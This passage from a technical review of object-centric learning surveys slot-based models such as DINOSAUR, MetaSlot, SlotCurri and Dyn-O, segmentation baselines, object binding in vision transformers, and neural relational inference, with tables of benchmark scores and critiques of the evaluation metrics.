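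The same thing happens with real photographs. Benchmarks such as Pascal VOC have two sets of labels, one outlining each object separately and the other outlining all objects of a class together. A slot covering two dogs of equal size has an overlap of 0.5 with each dog but an overlap of 1 with the class "dog". *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) reports that DINOSAUR's mean best overlap (mBO) on Pascal VOC is 0.44 with individual labels and 0.51 with class labels.

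A published score therefore measures how closely a model matches one set of annotators' choices, not how well it finds objects in general. It still allows a fair comparison of two models on the same labels, if the goal is to match those labels. A drop in score from one dataset to another may partly reflect a change in what the annotators counted as an object.

FG-ARI also treats the two kinds of error unequally, because large objects contain far more pixel pairs than small ones. Suppose an image has two objects of 100 pixels and one of 5. A model that puts the small object in the same slot as a large one gets an FG-ARI of 0.95. A model that finds all three but splits one large object in half gets 0.76. Their mBO scores, ignoring the background, are 0.67 and 0.83, which reverses the ranking.

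### Why spare slots split objects

In most slot models, no part of the training loss specifically rewards using one slot per object. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (Moon, Seong and Heo, 2026) argues that because more slots generally improve the reconstruction, the loss encourages the model to use all of them, even if that means splitting an object across several slots.

The way Slot Attention updates its slots also affects what counts as one object. It updates each slot with a weighted average of features, and *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler, 2024) proves that this average does not reveal how much of the image the slot holds. Suppose 50 of an image's 100 locations are the same red, and slot 1 has 90% of the attention at each of them while slot 2 has 10%. If neither slot attends to any other location,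 both averages are the same red, so both slots move towards red and slot 2 competes more strongly for the same object.

Their alternative takes the weighted sum and divides it by the total number of locations. Slot 1 then receives 0.45 times the red feature and slot 2 receives 0.05 times it, which gives the update network the information it would need to let slot 2 fade. A second version learns the scale of the sum during training through batch normalisation. Krimmel and colleagues trained models on MOVi-C and tested them with 24 slots on MOVi-D, which has up to 23 objects in a scene. The table gives the median FG-ARI:

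| Training scenes and slots | Average (original) | Scaled sum | Batch-normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 objects, 11 slots | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Up to 6 objects, 11 slots | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Up to 6 objects, 7 slots | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Both new versions helped in every row, but training with fewer spare slots helped about as much. On CLEVR, the original average separated objects in all five runs, while each new version divided the image by area instead of by object in two of five. Krimmel and colleagues left those failed runs out of the mean scores, as Locatello and colleagues had done with theirs, so the scores don't show this advantage of the original average.

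### Removing, merging and adding slots

*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets the number of slots vary with the scene. It runs Slot Attention once and matches each slot to the nearest of 512 learned prototypes. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps one and drops the rest, then runs Slot Attention again from the remaining prototypes. Compared with ordinary Slot Attention, it raised FG-ARI from 0.39 to 0.40 and mBO from 0.28 to 0.30 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. On real videos, it raised VideoSAUR's FG-ARI from 0.49 to 0.67. With a diffusion decoder on ClevrTex, a set of rendered scenes with complex textures, FG-ARI fell from 0.83 to 0.78.

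The prototypes could help someone interpret the slots, because they often correspond to a type of thing. For example, slots that started from prototype 268 all held keyboards. But two keyboards in one photograph might match the same prototype and end up with one slot between them.

Chatzisavvas and colleagues merge slots instead of deleting them. They measure the overlap between two slots from their shares p_n and q_n of each location:

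overlap = Σ_n p_n q_n / Σ_n (p_n + q_n − p_n q_n)

If two slots each take half of every location on a dog, their overlap is 0.25/0.75, or one third. This is the maximum, because the shares at a location cannot add up to more than 1. If one slot takes the head and the other takes the body, with no location shared, the overlap is zero. The method merges the most overlapping pair, weighting each slot by how much of the image it holds, and repeats until every overlap is below a threshold. It can therefore merge slots that share the same locations on an object, but it will leave an object split if each slot holds a separate part.

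Adding slot merging to DINOSAUR during training raised mBO from 0.44 to 0.48 on Pascal VOC and from 0.42 to 0.48 on MOVi-C. Deactivating the extra slots without combining their contents gave no improvement on Pascal VOC. Chatzisavvas and colleagues also edited images by removing slots. Without merging, part of a removed object often stayed in the picture because other slots still described it. A person reading a world model would have the same problem if a slot held only half of an object's description.

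Moon and colleagues try to prevent the split with SlotCurri, a method that begins training with two slots and adds more in stages. It copies the slots responsible for the most reconstruction error and adds noise so that each copy can settle on a different region. On YouTube-VIS, a set of real videos, the full method scored 0.45 on FG-ARI and 0.36 on mBO, compared with 0.38 and 0.34 for SlotContrast. Some of the gain came from a loss that sharpens boundaries and from running each video forwards and then backwards. Someone still has to choose the final number of slots for each dataset.

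Moon and colleagues treat the higher FG-ARI as direct evidence of less fragmentation. Chatzisavvas and colleagues refuse to report FG-ARI because it favours merging, and note that their own method doubled it on MOVi-E, from 0.32 to 0.64. Their caution seems right, because FG-ARI falls only a little when a small object is merged into a larger one's slot. But Moon and colleagues also have better evidence, because they counted fragmentation and merging separately. The average number of slots per detected object fell from 1.38 to 1.26, and the number of objects per slot fell from 1.21 to 1.18. Even so, only 30% of the labelled objects had a slot whose mask overlapped them by at least half, up from 25%. On MOVi-E, where the main difficulty is merging many small objects, SlotCurri barely improved on SlotContrast.

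### Telling the model what to look for

Words can also determine what counts as one object. *GLASS* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) captions each training image with a model and keeps the nouns that match COCO's object classes. An image generator then makes a new picture from the caption, and its attention to each noun gives a rough mask that the slots learn to match.

Because the word "dog" covers a whole dog and also several dogs, this guidance discourages the model from splitting one dog but encourages it to merge two. Singh and colleagues counter the merging with DINOSAUR's feature reconstruction, which favours individual objects. They report gains of about 9% on Pascal VOC and 5% on COCO over earlier slot methods, on a measure like mBO that allows each slot to match only one object. The level of detail now comes from COCO's list of categories, which includes "dog" and "cup" but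 not "ear" or "handle".

A person can also point to the objects. When Zimmermann and colleagues gave SAVi a box around each object in the first frame, recall improved on MOVi-A, and both precision and recall improved on the more complex MOVi-C. Boxes for the last frame made the results even more stable. This might be practical for a robot working with a few known items, but the boxes are labels, so the model no longer finds the objects by itself.

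A hierarchy would avoid the choice by keeping both levels. In the six-pixel image, a model could hold three part slots and record that two of them belong together. It would then match both the whole-object labels and the part labels, each at its own level. A person could read "cup" and then find the handle among its parts. But the transition model would have to keep the levels consistent, so that moving the cup also moved its handle. Moon and colleagues list hierarchies of slots at several scales as future work.

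### Is there a true decomposition to read?

We therefore can't say that any model has found the true objects. The slot count, training objective and labels each change which objects a model finds, and unlabelled images can't show which set is right. The proofs don't settle this, because their assumptions define the true objects. Under Brady and colleagues' irreducibility condition, for instance, a tree is one object because its leaves share its position. Someone who wants to treat each leaf as an object can reject that definition without disputing the theorem.

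Another response is that a world model needs only a decomposition that predicts well and supports control. On this view, the gripper and the cup can share a slot as long as the robot can still pour. C-SWM's best long-range predictions in Pong came from a single slot, and Nazirjonov and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, better slot scores no longer improved planning.

This second view is convincing for a planner, but accepting it means giving up most of the claim that slots are readable. A latent that stores the sum and difference of two blocks' positions would also qualify, so the readability of slots needs separate evidence.

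Under the first view, slots can still be read as objects. A model can match a stated division, such as the household items outlined in MOVi's labels, and anyone can check whether it does. For a reader, consistency matters more than agreement with a particular set of labels. A slot that always holds one side of a cube is readable once someone has worked out what it holds, even if it lowers the FG-ARI, but a slot that holds a person's torso in one video and a head with a strip of wall in the next is not. An average score could fail to distinguish these two cases.

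## Do slots still match objects in complex scenes?

Slot Attention separated the plain solids of CLEVR6 almost perfectly, with an FG-ARI of 0.99. Slot models do much worse on scenes with textures, clutter or moving cameras, and segmentation models trained on labelled masks now outline objects far better. The case for using slots in a world model therefore depends more on the other information they contain than on their masks.

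### From plain solids to real video

After plain solids, the usual next test is MOVi-C, whose scenes contain 3 to 10 textured objects, followed by MOVi-E, with 11 to 23. DINOSAUR made slots usable on such scenes by training them to reconstruct pretrained features instead of pixels. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DINOSAUR scored an FG-ARI of 0.67 and an mBO of 0.35 on MOVi-C. A later version also fine-tunes the image encoder. Fine-tuning had spoiled the slots in the original DINOSAUR, but the later version computes the target features with a separate network, so they don't change as the encoder learns. In the same comparison, this version scored 0.73 and 0.44 on MOVi-C, but its mBO on MOVi-E was only 0.30.

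Scores drop again on photographs and real videos. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gain on real video, but its main metric is ARI, which also counts background pixels.

| Scenes | Model | FG-ARI | mBO | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain solids (CLEVR6) | Slot Attention, 2020 | 0.99 | – | Slots compete for locations |
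| Textured objects (MOVi-C) | Fine-tuned DINOSAUR, 2025 | 0.73 | 0.44 | Pretrained features, adapted encoder |
| Many textured objects (MOVi-E) | Fine-tuned DINOSAUR, 2025 | 0.71 | 0.30 | As above |
| Photographs (COCO) | MetaSlot, 2025 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Number of slots varies by image |
| Real video (YouTube-VIS) | SlotCurri, 2026 | 0.45 | 0.36 | Training adds slots in stages |
| Real video (YouTube-VIS) | SemanticSlots, 2026 | ARI: 0.87 | 0.63 | Decoder also receives image features |

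The rows are only roughly comparable, partly because the video scores cover whole clips. Results for the same model can also differ between papers. VideoSAUR's FG-ARI on real videos was below 0.38 in the comparison with SlotContrast but reached 0.49 in the one with MetaSlot.

Most video models rebuild each frame's features from the slots alone, so the slots must record where each object is. In SemanticSlots, Sabri and colleagues relax this requirement with a decoder that rebuilds a frame patch by patch and receives the frame's earlier patches along with the slots. To show the difference, they computed slots from one image and decoded them against a shifted copy. The usual decoders put the object back in its old place, while theirs placed it in the new one. They trained only on still images, and a version that computes slots once, from the first frame, could still segment the rest of the video.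 The default version, which produced the scores above, updates the slots at every frame.

Its mBO on YouTube-VIS was 21 points above the best earlier result, so its masks are better. The ARI of 0.87 is harder to interpret, because ARI can be high even when a model doesn't separate the objects. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 80 are background and two objects cover 10 each. A model that puts the background in one slot and both objects in another has an ARI of 0.95 and an FG-ARI of 0.

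These slots are also less suitable for a world model, despite the better masks. Sabri and colleagues describe them as encoding what an object is, while the decoder's attention finds where it is in each frame. A rollout has no new frames in which to find the object, so if the slots really contain no positions, a transition model that received only the slots could not predict whether a ball was about to hit a block.

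### Segmentation models outline objects better

Rubinstein and colleagues argue that slot research has spent too much effort on separating objects, because segmentation models already do this well. They tested two of these models on the MOVi images without further training. High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) had been trained on 151,000 images with labelled masks, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) on 11 million images.

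| Model | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| DINOSAUR | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| HQES | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SAM | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The slot models are closest on MOVi-C's FG-ARI and furthest behind on mBO. The fine-tuned DINOSAUR is behind even though it is the only model in the table that had trained on MOVi scenes.

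Rubinstein and colleagues argue that this largely achieves the original goal of representing each object separately, because an ordinary image encoder can process each segmented object. They also see no reason for object learning to avoid labels, since infants learn from motion, depth and other cues as well as from images.

To show a use for separated objects, Rubinstein and colleagues built a classifier that cuts out each object, places it on a grey background and passes it to CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. On Waterbirds, a test with misleading backgrounds, accuracy in the worst-scoring group rose from 83.6% for the whole image to 96.0% with HQES masks and 92.1% with masks from the fine-tuned DINOSAUR. But these results used the correct label to choose which object to classify. When the system chose without the label, accuracy with HQES masks was 86.8%, and on another test,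 ImageNet-9, it was lower than plain CLIP's. They consider choosing the right object the main unsolved problem.

A mask gives an object's outline in one image, but a world model also needs the object's speed and how it will react to a push. Masks made separately for each image also don't link an object in one image to the same object in the next. Encoding each cut-out object produces a compact description, but the classifier first enlarges the cut-out to the size of the full image, which discards the object's position and size. A model can name a bird without these, but it needs them to predict collisions.

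A robot experiment gives this reply some support. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies from demonstrations using different visual representations. Slot-based policies learned to control the robot, while policies that used SAM masks with DINOv2 features did not. Chapin and colleagues blame the lack of object positions, masks that changed erratically over time, and the time needed to compute the masks. But they had deliberately left out the positions, which can be calculated from the masks. The result shows that masks and appearance features alone are not enough, though a better-designed system built on masks might still work. Some segmentation models, such as SAM 2, also handle video, which weakens the objection about following the same object over time.

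### Dyn-O and the Procgen games

Segmentation models can also help to train slots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dyn-O* to build a slot-based world model for Procgen, a collection of 2D video games with automatically generated levels. They chose seven games with moving objects and varied layouts, and excluded mazes and a game in which colour matters for play. For each game, they collected a million steps from a trained agent on 200 levels.

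Dyn-O uses Cosmos, a pretrained image compressor that stays fixed, to turn each frame into 196 patch features. Slot Attention groups these into 31, 47 or 63 slots of 256 numbers each, depending on the game. A decoder rebuilds the patch features from the slots, and the Cosmos decoder turns them back into an image. The loss combines the errors in the rebuilt features and image.

Training on this loss alone often split one fish across several slots. Wang and colleagues therefore used SAM 2 to segment the frames and, during part of the training, allowed each slot to attend only to one segmented object. Running SAM 2 at every step of a game would be too slow, so the encoder has to learn to work without it. After u of U training updates, the probability of leaving out the masks is

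log(1 + u) / log(1 + U).

Their settings imply about 234,000 updates. The formula then leaves out the masks 63% of the time after only 1% of training, and 81% of the time after 10%. The masks are therefore mainly an early push towards whole objects. The table compares the resulting FG-ARI with versions that always or never use masks:

| Game | Masks never | Dyn-O | Masks always |
|---|---|---|---|
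| Bigfish | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Coinrun | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Dodgeball | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Starpilot | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Wang and colleagues write that Dyn-O beats the version without masks in every game, but it is slightly behind in Starpilot. Slots match the objects closely only in Bigfish. In Coinrun, even permanent masks reach just 0.33, possibly because SAM 2 and the labels divide that game differently.

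At each step, Dyn-O uses attention to give every slot information from all the slots and the action. A state-space model, a kind of recurrent network suited to long sequences, then updates a separate memory for each slot. Dyn-O uses these memories to predict the next frame's slots, the reward and whether the game ends.

Wang and colleagues tested 20-step rollouts on 500 new levels. They gave DreamerV3 the same Cosmos features and also tested a version of Dyn-O that treats each of the 196 patches as a slot. The table shows three of their four image measures: LPIPS, Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of real and predicted videos, and PSNR, which compares pixels. Lower is better for FVD and LPIPS, and higher is better for PSNR.

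| Game | DreamerV3: FVD / LPIPS / PSNR | Dyn-O: FVD / LPIPS / PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 567 / 0.39 / 19.3 | 127 / 0.25 / 20.3 |
| Caveflyer | 1,105 / 0.53 / 12.0 | 878 / 0.61 / 10.8 |
| Coinrun | 530 / 0.34 / 14.2 | 266 / 0.28 / 13.6 |
| Dodgeball | 904 / 0.42 / 16.1 | 373 / 0.14 / 20.9 |
| Ninja | 423 / 0.48 / 12.6 | 314 / 0.45 / 12.0 |
| Starpilot | 626 / 0.37 / 20.0 | 211 / 0.22 / 20.6 |
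| Average | 693 / 0.42 / 15.7 | 361 / 0.33 / 16.3 |

Dyn-O has better FVD than DreamerV3 in every game, but DreamerV3 does better on pixels in three of the six and on three of the four measures in Caveflyer. The averages cover the six games and leave out the seventh, Jumper. The version with patches averaged 538 on FVD and 0.41 on LPIPS, so object slots did better with far fewer vectors. In the Bigfish example from Wang and colleagues, Dyn-O tracks every fish until step 15, while the other models lose several small ones before step 10.

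Dyn-O's slots barely matched the labelled objects in Coinrun, yet its FVD there was half of DreamerV3's. Accurate rollouts are therefore weak evidence that each slot holds one object.

**What changes and what stays the same.** Dyn-O can also split each slot into a static part for lasting properties, such as colour, and a dynamic part for changing ones, such as position. Two networks compute the parts from the slot, with c for the static part and v for the dynamic one:

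c^k = M_c(z^k), v^k = M_v(z^k)

One loss pulls a slot's static part, c, towards its own value at other times and away from the static parts of other slots. Without the push away from other slots, every static part could become the same constant. Another network must rebuild the whole slot from c and the dynamic part, v, so v has to contain whatever information c lacks.

Each part has 256 numbers, as many as the slot, so v could copy all of it. To discourage this, Wang and colleagues train a discriminator network to detect whether a static part c and a dynamic part v come from the same slot. If v contained the colour red, the discriminator could match it with a red c. M_v is trained to make the discriminator fail, which pushes colour out of v.

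To check the result, they sorted each property into ten ranges and trained a linear classifier to predict the range. These are the accuracies for Coinrun, in %:

| Input to the classifier | Red value | Horizontal position | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole slot | 83.5 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| Static part | 67.3 | 34.9 | 75.3 |
| Dynamic part | 47.7 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Random features | 25.8 | 29.3 | 73.3 |

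Position and area can be predicted from the static part about as accurately as from random features, so it contains almost no information about either. The dynamic part contains a fair amount of colour information, and each part is less informative than the whole slot about the properties it is meant to capture. The two parts are therefore only partly separated, although Wang and colleagues call them truly disentangled.

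The split does allow some convincing edits. Wang and colleagues swapped the static part of the player's character between two starting states and ran each for 30 steps. The character changed colour, while its movements and the rest of the scene stayed nearly the same. Swapping the static parts of the floor changed only the floor's colour. These are selected examples with no reported success rate, and they change only appearance, which has little effect on play in the chosen games. They do not test whether moving an object in the latent state would have the right consequences.

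Wang and colleagues also trained policies on frozen slots and on raw Cosmos features. The policies trained on slots earned higher rewards in all three games tested, including 19.2 against 8.8 in Starpilot. Because all the policies learned by playing the games, the result is evidence that Dyn-O's slots are a useful description of the current frame, but it does not show that an agent can learn from Dyn-O's rollouts.

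### When distractors enter the slots

Chapin and colleagues' robot study shows what happens when a scene contains more objects than the slots can hold. They used a video version of DINOSAUR with DINOv2 features and ten slots, and kept it frozen while a policy learned from demonstrations. They then added unfamiliar distractor objects or changed the textures or lighting in MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

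Under new lighting, policies using slots from a model trained on ordinary photographs succeeded 71% of the time, against 52% for policies using DINOv2 features directly. With distractors, the slot policies did worse, succeeding 21% of the time against 39%. In the attention maps, the slots for the background and the robot arm hardly changed, but features of the distractors leaked into the slots for the gripper and the object it had to handle, which may explain the worse result.

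Chapin and colleagues then changed the number of slots in a version trained on robot videos, and trained a new policy for each number. In scenes with distractors, the success rate was only 34% with four slots. Four slots cannot separately hold a robot, an object, a goal, a background and any distractors, so some must merge. With 20 slots, the rate rose to 60%. In scenes without distractors, it fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with more, so no single number worked best for both kinds of scene. They suggest that the extra slots split useful objects into parts and give the policy more irrelevant vectors to filter out.

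On a real robot with distractors in the scene, slots still outperformed DINOv2. The version trained on robot videos succeeded 37% of the time and the one trained on photographs 27%, compared with 6% for DINOv2. Each figure comes from about 48 attempts, so only the large gaps are informative. Slots can therefore help a robot in a cluttered scene even though they are unreliable to read there. A slot identified as the gripper may also contain a nearby mug, and a reader wouldn't know without checking the slot's mask.

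### Finding objects without slots

The pretrained networks underneath these models may already group patches into objects. Many are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between them through attention. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to decide whether two patches, with features x and y, belong to the same object:

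p(same object) = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b is a learned number, and σ turns the result into a probability. On photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with labelled objects, the probe classified 90.2% of pairs correctly with the large DINOv2 model. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, because most pairs come from different objects. CLIP reached 82.9%, and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, reached 76.3%. The training objective therefore matters more than the transformer design.

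The network also seems to use this information. When Li and colleagues took the part of the features that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches, a segmentation model's overlap with individual labelled objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%.

They also made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. The middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the individual cars, but later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. This is a serious loss for a world model, because two cars of the same kind can move in different directions.

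Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the average accuracy hides a strong effect of distance. For two patches of the same object, d patches apart, the probability that the probe groups them roughly follows

P(d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c.

On COCO photographs with DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, λ was about 5.5 and c about 0.43, so the part that depends on distance drops to 37% of its initial value after 5.5 patches and to 14% after 11. On ADE20K, accuracy for pairs within an object fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more. The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Singal, the sole author, cautions that λ depends on the choice of probe, but the decline appeared with three kinds of probe and on both datasets.

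Even an accurate probe only predicts whether pairs of patches belong together, and those predictions may not group the patches into consistent objects. Suppose patches A, B and C lie along a train. The probe may group A with B and B with C but, because of the distance, not A with C. A model could recover the whole train by linking the pairs, but this might also join it to a second train beside it. Slots avoid this problem by dividing each patch among a fixed set of vectors, although the division may be wrong.

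In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) tested whether dividing an image into slots helps a model answer questions about it. They trained 684 transformers on 15 kinds of image representation, with questions such as how many small green objects share a material with the purple cube. Without any fine-tuning, large pretrained models such as DINOv2 did as well as the best slot models or better.

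Slots made objects' properties easier to use. When Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues put slots on top of DINOv2, a small two-layer transformer answered questions better from the slots than from DINOv2's own patches on two of the three synthetic datasets and on one set of real photographs. With five or more layers, the transformer did almost as well with the patches, so the patches already contained the objects' properties, but it took a larger network to extract them. On CLEVR, the slots did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to training being sensitive to its settings.

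MAE was among the best pretrained models in this study, even though Li and colleagues found little sign of object grouping in its features. A network may therefore do well on questions about objects without an easily readable grouping of patches, or the transformer trained on top of it may do the grouping.

Mask quality was also a poor predictor of how useful the slots were. On CLEVRTex, a set of textured scenes, STEVE segmented objects badly but had the second-best question-answering accuracy among the slot models, while a version of Slot Attention with the second-best ARI, a segmentation score, answered questions poorly. Dittadi and colleagues had found that better masks went with more useful slots, but this does not seem to hold for every task and dataset. Accuracy on a simpler test, predicting each object's properties from the representation, was much more closely related to question-answering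 accuracy.

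## Can a model infer which objects interact from their motion alone?

A slot that holds exactly one object does not show which other objects affect it, and neither do C-SWM's messages, which link every pair of slots. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced neural relational inference (NRI), a model that can leave links out. NRI takes recordings of moving objects, infers the type of link between each pair, and predicts later motion from those links. It needs no labelled interactions.

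NRI takes each object's position and velocity as input, not images, so another system must first find and track the objects. If a slot switched from one ball to another halfway through a video, NRI would receive a single trajectory that combined the motion of both balls.

### From motion to a graph and back

An encoder turns the trajectories into a graph, and a decoder predicts the motion from that graph. The encoder does not know the links yet, so it begins by passing messages between all pairs:

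h_i = f_1(x_i)

h_(i,j) = f_2(h_i, h_j)

h′_j = f_3(Σ_{i≠j} h_(i,j))

h′_(i,j) = f_4(h′_i, h′_j)

Here x_i is the whole trajectory of object i, 49 time steps in the simulations, and each f is a small neural network. The last vector contains L numbers, one for each edge type, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

The first pair vector, h_(i,j), depends only on the trajectories of balls i and j, so it can wrongly suggest that they interact. If ball 1 pulls ball 2 and ball 2 pulls ball 3, the movements of balls 1 and 3 will be related although they don't interact directly. The second round adds information from all the other balls, so the encoder may be able to attribute the relationship to ball 2.

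Five particles form 20 ordered pairs, so with two edge types there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible graphs. Ten particles form 90 ordered pairs, which gives about 1.2 × 10^27 graphs. The encoder gives each pair its own edge-type probabilities and treats the pairs as independent given the trajectories, so it doesn't have to score whole graphs.

The decoder needs a definite type for each pair, but choosing one is a sudden jump, and training by gradients needs smooth changes. NRI therefore samples a smooth approximation:

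z_(i,j) = softmax((h′_(i,j) + g) / τ)

The random numbers in g come from a Gumbel distribution. If you add such noise to the scores and pick the largest sum, you pick each type with exactly its softmax probability. Suppose the scores are 1 for "spring" and 0 for "no spring", which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%, and the noise is 0.2 and 0.9. The sums are then 1.2 and 0.9. With τ = 0.5, the value used in training, the sample is 65% spring and 35% no spring. With τ = 0.1, it would be 95% and 5%. After training, the model samples a single type for each pair.

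The decoder has a separate network f_l for each edge type l:

m_(i,j) = Σ_l z_(i,j),l f_l(x_i^t, x_j^t)

x̂_j^{t+1} = x_j^t + f_v(Σ_{i≠j} m_(i,j))

The training objective rewards accurate predictions and subtracts a cost for each pair:

log p(x | z) − Σ_{i≠j} KL(q(z_(i,j)) ‖ p(z_(i,j)))

The penalty measures how far the encoder's probabilities, q, depart from a prior, p, that the researchers choose. If the prior gives two types equal probability, the penalty for certainty is ln 2 = 0.69 whichever type the encoder picks. For human motion, Kipf and colleagues used four types and gave "no link" a prior probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.03. The penalty is then 0.09 for being certain that a link is absent and 3.5 for being certain that a link of a particular type is present. A link is worth including only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the difference.

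### Why the decoder must predict several steps ahead

Over a single step, objects move almost as if nothing were acting on them. Suppose a spring changes a ball's speed by 0.01 per step. A decoder that ignores the spring predicts a position 0.005 away from the true one after one step, but 0.5 away after ten. Training minimises the squared error, which is 10,000 times larger after ten steps than after one.

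A decoder trained on single steps could ignore the graph with almost no penalty. To counter this, Kipf and colleagues made the decoder run on its own predictions for ten steps before giving it the true state again. They also used a separate network for each edge type, which makes the graph harder to ignore. The decoder still often ignored the graph at higher learning rates.

Their results on coupled oscillators show that short-term predictions depend little on the links. One step ahead, a recurrent network without a graph had an error about 40 times smaller than a decoder given the true graph. Twenty steps ahead, NRI with its inferred graph did better than the recurrent network. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links, because the recurrent network had a memory and NRI's decoder used only the current state.

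### Springs, charges and oscillators

Kipf and colleagues tested NRI on three simulated systems whose true links they knew. In the first, springs join randomly chosen pairs of particles in a box. In the second, every pair of charged particles either attracts or repels. In the third, some oscillators influence each other's rhythm, and the model also receives each oscillator's natural frequency. They trained on 50,000 simulations of each system, and the links differed from one simulation to the next.

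The table gives the percentage of pairs with the correct edge type, where guessing scores about 50%. The correlation baseline links objects whose trajectories are correlated, and the supervised encoder trains on the true links. The last column gives the average number of ordered pairs per system that NRI misclassifies, calculated from its accuracy.

| System | Correlation | NRI | Supervised encoder | Wrong pairs, NRI |
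|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 particles, springs | 52.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0 of 20 |
| 5 charged particles | 55.8 | 82.1 | 95.0 | 4 of 20 |
| 5 oscillators | 62.8 | 96.0 | 99.7 | 1 of 20 |
| 10 particles, springs | 50.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 1 of 90 |
| 10 charged particles | 51.4 | 70.8 | 94.6 | 26 of 90 |
| 10 oscillators | 59.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 22 of 90 |

NRI infers spring connections with few errors. In a system where no particles interacted, a model trained on springs also correctly classified 98.4% of the pairs as unconnected. With ten charges or oscillators, NRI gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong, while the supervised encoder still scores about 95% or more. The trajectories therefore contain information about the interactions that training on prediction does not extract.

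Training is also less reliable than the spring results suggest. *Diffusion model for relational inference* (2024) reports that NRI scored only 52.5% on five particles with springs when trained without data augmentation, which is barely better than guessing. *Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems* (Webb, Day and colleagues, 2019) identifies one way training can fail. The encoder can use the edge types as a code for the trajectories themselves, so the decoder can reproduce the motion without learning any interactions. Twenty pairs can store 20 bits with two edge types and 60 bits with eight, which fits the paper's finding that the problem gets worse as the number of types grows.

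Such a model can reconstruct the recordings it receives but cannot predict what happens next. Webb and colleagues fixed this by giving the encoder the first half of each recording and training the decoder to predict the second half. Without this change, accuracy often stayed at chance.

### What an inferred edge means

The learned edge types are unlabelled, so type 1 might mean "spring" in one trained model and "no spring" in the next. Kipf and colleagues therefore calculated the accuracy under both labellings and reported the higher one, which is a fair test of whether the model separates the two kinds of pair. Someone who does not know the true links has to work out what each type means, for example by setting every edge to one type and checking how the predicted motion changes.

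The absence of a link can also be misleading. In the spring experiments, both edge types had a decoder network, so two particles without a spring could still exchange messages. For the oscillators and human motion, Kipf and colleagues reserved one edge type that sends no messages. Stanić, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) always do this in *Hierarchical Relational Inference*, because otherwise information passes between unconnected objects.

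A correct link shows that one object affects another but not how, because a neural network computes the effect. *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* (2026) argues that treating the dynamics as a black box in this way limits interpretability and leaves the methods open to spurious associations.

Several experiments show that a model can predict motion accurately while inferring some of the links between objects incorrectly. For charged particles, NRI's one-step predictions were almost as accurate as those of a decoder given the true graph, although it got nearly a fifth of the pairs wrong. Kipf and colleagues explain that particles far apart exert little force on each other, so assigning a pair the wrong interaction type hardly changes the prediction.

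*Discovering Latent Representations of Relations for Interacting Systems* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2021) gave NRI four edge types for a system with only two, gravity and no interaction. Prediction error fell from 0.011 to 0.008, but accuracy in identifying the links also fell, from 92% to 81%. Webb and colleagues replaced the sampled edges with numbers between 0 and 1 in a system with three kinds of force. Prediction error 20 steps ahead fell by about a quarter, but the share of pairs for which the model identified every force correctly fell from 63% to 45%.

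This matters most for real recordings, which have no true graph for comparison. Kipf and colleagues applied NRI to 31 points tracked on the body of a walking person. One edge type mostly joined a hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand. A graph that followed the skeleton gave worse predictions than the learned one. The hands do not pull on each other, but both arms follow the same gait, so the position of one helps to predict the position of the other. These edges are better read as predictive relationships than as forces.

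Models with two and four edge types predicted the walk almost equally well, but Kipf and colleagues preferred four types with the prior that favours few links because the resulting graph was easier to interpret and draw.

They also tested NRI on 12,000 short recordings of the pick and roll, a basketball play in which one player blocks a defender to free the player with the ball. One edge type mostly connected the ball and the player holding it to everyone else, and the other mostly connected the remaining three players. This division is sensible, but NRI predicted the play no better than a model that linked every pair.

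Lee and colleagues argue that the links their model inferred in basketball are probably meaningful because it predicted the players' movements best. Their gravity experiment casts doubt on this argument, because the version that predicted better inferred worse links.

### Hidden objects

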